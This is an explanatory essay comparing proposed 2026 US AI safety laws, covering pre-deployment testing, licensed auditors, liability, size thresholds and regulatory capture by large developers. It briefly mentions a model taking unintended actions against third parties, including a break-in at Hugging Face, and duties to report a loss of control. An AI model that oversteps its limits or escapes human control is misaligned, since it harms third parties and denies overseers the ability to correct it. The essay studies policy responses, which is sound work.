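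The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. This matters because a model can do harm, or speed up the development of its successor, without reaching a customer. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

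It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the race between developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office for testing AI, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model, described earlier, a common limit on capability research reduced the danger far more than extra safety work did. But CAISI would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't agreed on one.

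The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing law under which developers can't release anything until the government approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to act to stop a release, so a slow or understaffed regulator would let more models through.

#### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The original bill would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation with continuing access to unredacted records, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

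The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's other main duties, and a willful violation would be a crime. The criminal penalty probably matters most, because the developer with $60 billion of revenue might willingly pay $10 million a day, about 6% of its sales, to stay ahead of a rival.

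The verification organisations would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the economists' standard for how much safety is enough, and unlike a developer's own calculation, it includes harm to everyone. It could be quite permissive. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, so it would pass if its benefits came to $50 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, so an organisation that wanted to please its client could easily choose 0.1% instead.

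The bill partly addresses that temptation. A verification organisation would lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This works like the payment for vigilance in Bova and colleagues' analysis, since the organisation keeps earning only if it misses nothing serious. The bill would also require the organisations to report their income sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry.

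#### Liability and timing

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that fits the break-in at Hugging Face almost exactly. If victims didn't also have to prove carelessness, the rule would remove one of the main obstacles to suing a developer, though it couldn't make a company pay more than it is worth. The July FRONTIER Act relied on civil penalties, which punish a developer without compensating anyone it has harmed.

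The SAFE AI Act's weakest point is its timing. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The July FRONTIER Act was somewhat faster, with key regulations due 180 days after enactment and most developers' frameworks and first audits due after a year. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but a developer that released a new model every three months could release six before most of the SAFE AI Act applied.

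None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control the new Congress by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, though some sceptical Republicans may support new rules.

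### Whether rules protect the largest developers

A rule that every company has to follow usually costs a small company more in proportion to its size. Suppose an audit, a safety framework and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI would hardly notice. For a start-up that spends $20 million, the same duties would take half the budget, and investors might never fund it. The large developer would have fewer competitors, and customers would probably have less choice and pay higher prices. The GDPR had some effects like these, at least for a while.

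Size thresholds are the usual reply to the concern that regulation entrenches large developers. Supporters quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act argue that tying its duties to large investments leaves smaller companies free to build. The July version applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the rough calculation used earlier for a run ten times as large, that much computing would cost at least $28 million, so a small start-up adapting someone else's model wouldn't be affected.

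The heavier duties applied only to larger developers. A developer had to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit if, over the previous three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. Continuing outside verification started at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. Compliance costs of $10 million would be about 3% of a developer's annual AI spending at the lower threshold and 0.3% at the higher one. The burden is proportionally larger for the smaller company, but 3% seems unlikely to keep a serious competitor out.

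Because the July bill's thresholds required both high spending and substantial revenue, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have avoided the framework and the audit, though it would still have had to report incidents and obey emergency orders. Such a laboratory is among the developers that most need checking, because it has no customers to please and little to lose in court. Anthropic's policy framework avoids this gap because high spending alone is enough. It covers any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

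Another flaw in the House bill was that it let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a model with the abilities of today's 10²⁶-operation models may soon need only 10²⁵. That model would be just as dangerous, but the bill would not cover it. A bill could solve this by letting the regulator lower the thresholds too, although small developers would then be less certain about their future costs.

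#### When safety duties help newcomers

Stricter duties for large companies can also make it easier for new ones to enter the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (2025), by Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, shows how through a mathematical analysis of competition between an established AI company and a new one. The established company risks serious damage to its reputation if its model is unsafe, so it has to give up some performance for safety. The newcomer attracts less attention, so it can concentrate on performance and compete with much less training data.

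A law with a size threshold would have a similar effect, because it would hold the larger company to a stricter safety requirement. This is a good answer to the claim that safety rules always entrench incumbents, but it should worry people who care about safety, since the newcomer enters the market by being less careful. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. A small company does limited damage if its chatbot gives more bad advice than its rivals' chatbots, but it could do as much damage as a large company if its model can help design a virus.

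#### Conflicting goals and lost products

Regulation can also fail because it requires things that nobody knows how to do, or that can't all be done at once. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make this case in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a George Washington Law Review essay on proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. They argue that regulators lack agreed technical standards for qualities such as trustworthiness, and that laws meant to secure safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness together don't account for conflicts between these goals. OpenAI's use of private conversations to make ChatGPT less sycophantic is an example of such a conflict.

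The technical problem also applies to companies' own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and finds that its requirements for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. If such a law passed now, auditors would have to improvise. This is a strong argument for paying for research on testing first, or at the same time, but a weaker one against duties that don't depend on perfect tests, such as reporting a loss of control.

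Delay also has a cost. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If a new model were worth $3 billion a month to its users and developer, a 60-day review would cost $6 billion. To be worthwhile, the review would have to prevent at least that much expected harm, for example by cutting the chance of a $600 billion disaster by one percentage point. Very few AI products could justify such a review, though a model that might help attack a power grid possibly could.

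A review delay would hurt a developer less than it seems if its competitors faced the same wait, because only foreign and exempt developers could overtake it during the review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer's bill would also limit the delay by letting a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That would protect innovation from a slow agency, but it also means that an agency without enough staff would approve models by default.

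### Why AI companies ask to be regulated

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a skeptical Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

There are two common explanations for why AI companies want regulation. According to the race models, a company can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, because a rule that also binds its rivals needn't bankrupt anyone. The less flattering explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies want rules that they can afford to follow and their challengers can't, or weak rules that prevent stronger ones.

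The companies have a clear commercial motive. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. They are also often cheaper to run. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks commercial considerations also matter a great deal, since the companies have little to protect them from cheaper competitors.

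A rule can favour closed models without mentioning open ones. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have already downloaded. A duty to keep a working off switch would therefore be a minor expense for OpenAI but might be impossible to meet for a company that publishes its weights. Legislators may have good reasons to impose the duty anyway, because an open-weight model is harder to withdraw after something goes wrong, but it would still help the incumbents.

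Motives are hard to observe, so it makes more sense to examine what companies ask for. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025. A single national rule would spare companies, especially smaller ones, the expense of following many different state laws. If that rule were weak and overrode stronger state laws, it would also free the largest companies from the strictest requirements.

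#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would make covered developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

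The government would also have found it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge, who would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, and the department could never have set standards for what counts as a safe model.

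Hashim sees this as self-protection by a company that the executive branch had already targeted, which is plausible given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It doesn't look like an attempt to crush small rivals, because the bill covered only the largest developers, and it doesn't fit the idea of a company seeking a firm limit on everyone, including itself. Self-protection would give the court requirement a respectable purpose, since an administration that can suspend a model by decree could use that power to punish a company for refusing military work. But it is still a form of capture if it leaves the public with a weaker rule than it would otherwise have had.

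The July FRONTIER Act handled the risk of political abuse better. It would have let the government act before a court ruled, when speed may matter, but each order would have been time-limited and the Secretary would have had to defend it. Developers could also have challenged an order in court.

Anthropic has since shifted its position. After the leak, its head of federal affairs said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. On November 30, Amodei outlined tougher legislation, including government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Those rules would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. The shift suggests that public criticism influences the company's proposals, which is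 a reason to keep criticising them. Its lobbyists' support for a bill containing such rules in 2027, or lack of it, will be better evidence of the company's position than the essay.

### Public auditors and their limits

Government testing can reduce both capture and the burden on small companies. A developer can't choose the most lenient official or threaten to hire another one. If taxpayers cover the cost, smaller developers also avoid a large audit bill. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards, so that companies couldn't write their own, and to make independent audits mandatory.

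Gottheimer prefers government reviewers because private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to assess some of the gravest threats, such as help with biological weapons. ARI objected that the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately, years before the private auditors meant to replace them were in place. Trahan's revision meets much of this objection by keeping the stronger state laws.

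A weakness of public testing is that most of the people who can do it work for the companies or could earn much more there. *Trust but Verify* is a small example. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Another of its writers, Michael Chen, went instead to the California office that receives incident reports. None of these moves is improper. But officials who expect to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it, and a regulator that loses its best people will depend on the developers for advice.

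Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to reduce large developers' power directly. She proposes that every AI company should need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and that no company should own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority. Separating the two businesses could help a new developer that now has to rent chips from a competitor. The charter requirement could hurt new developers, since even a tiny company would need permission to exist, and the proposal doesn't define "AI company". A version that kept the separation but required charters only for the most dangerous models would help competition more and lose little safety.
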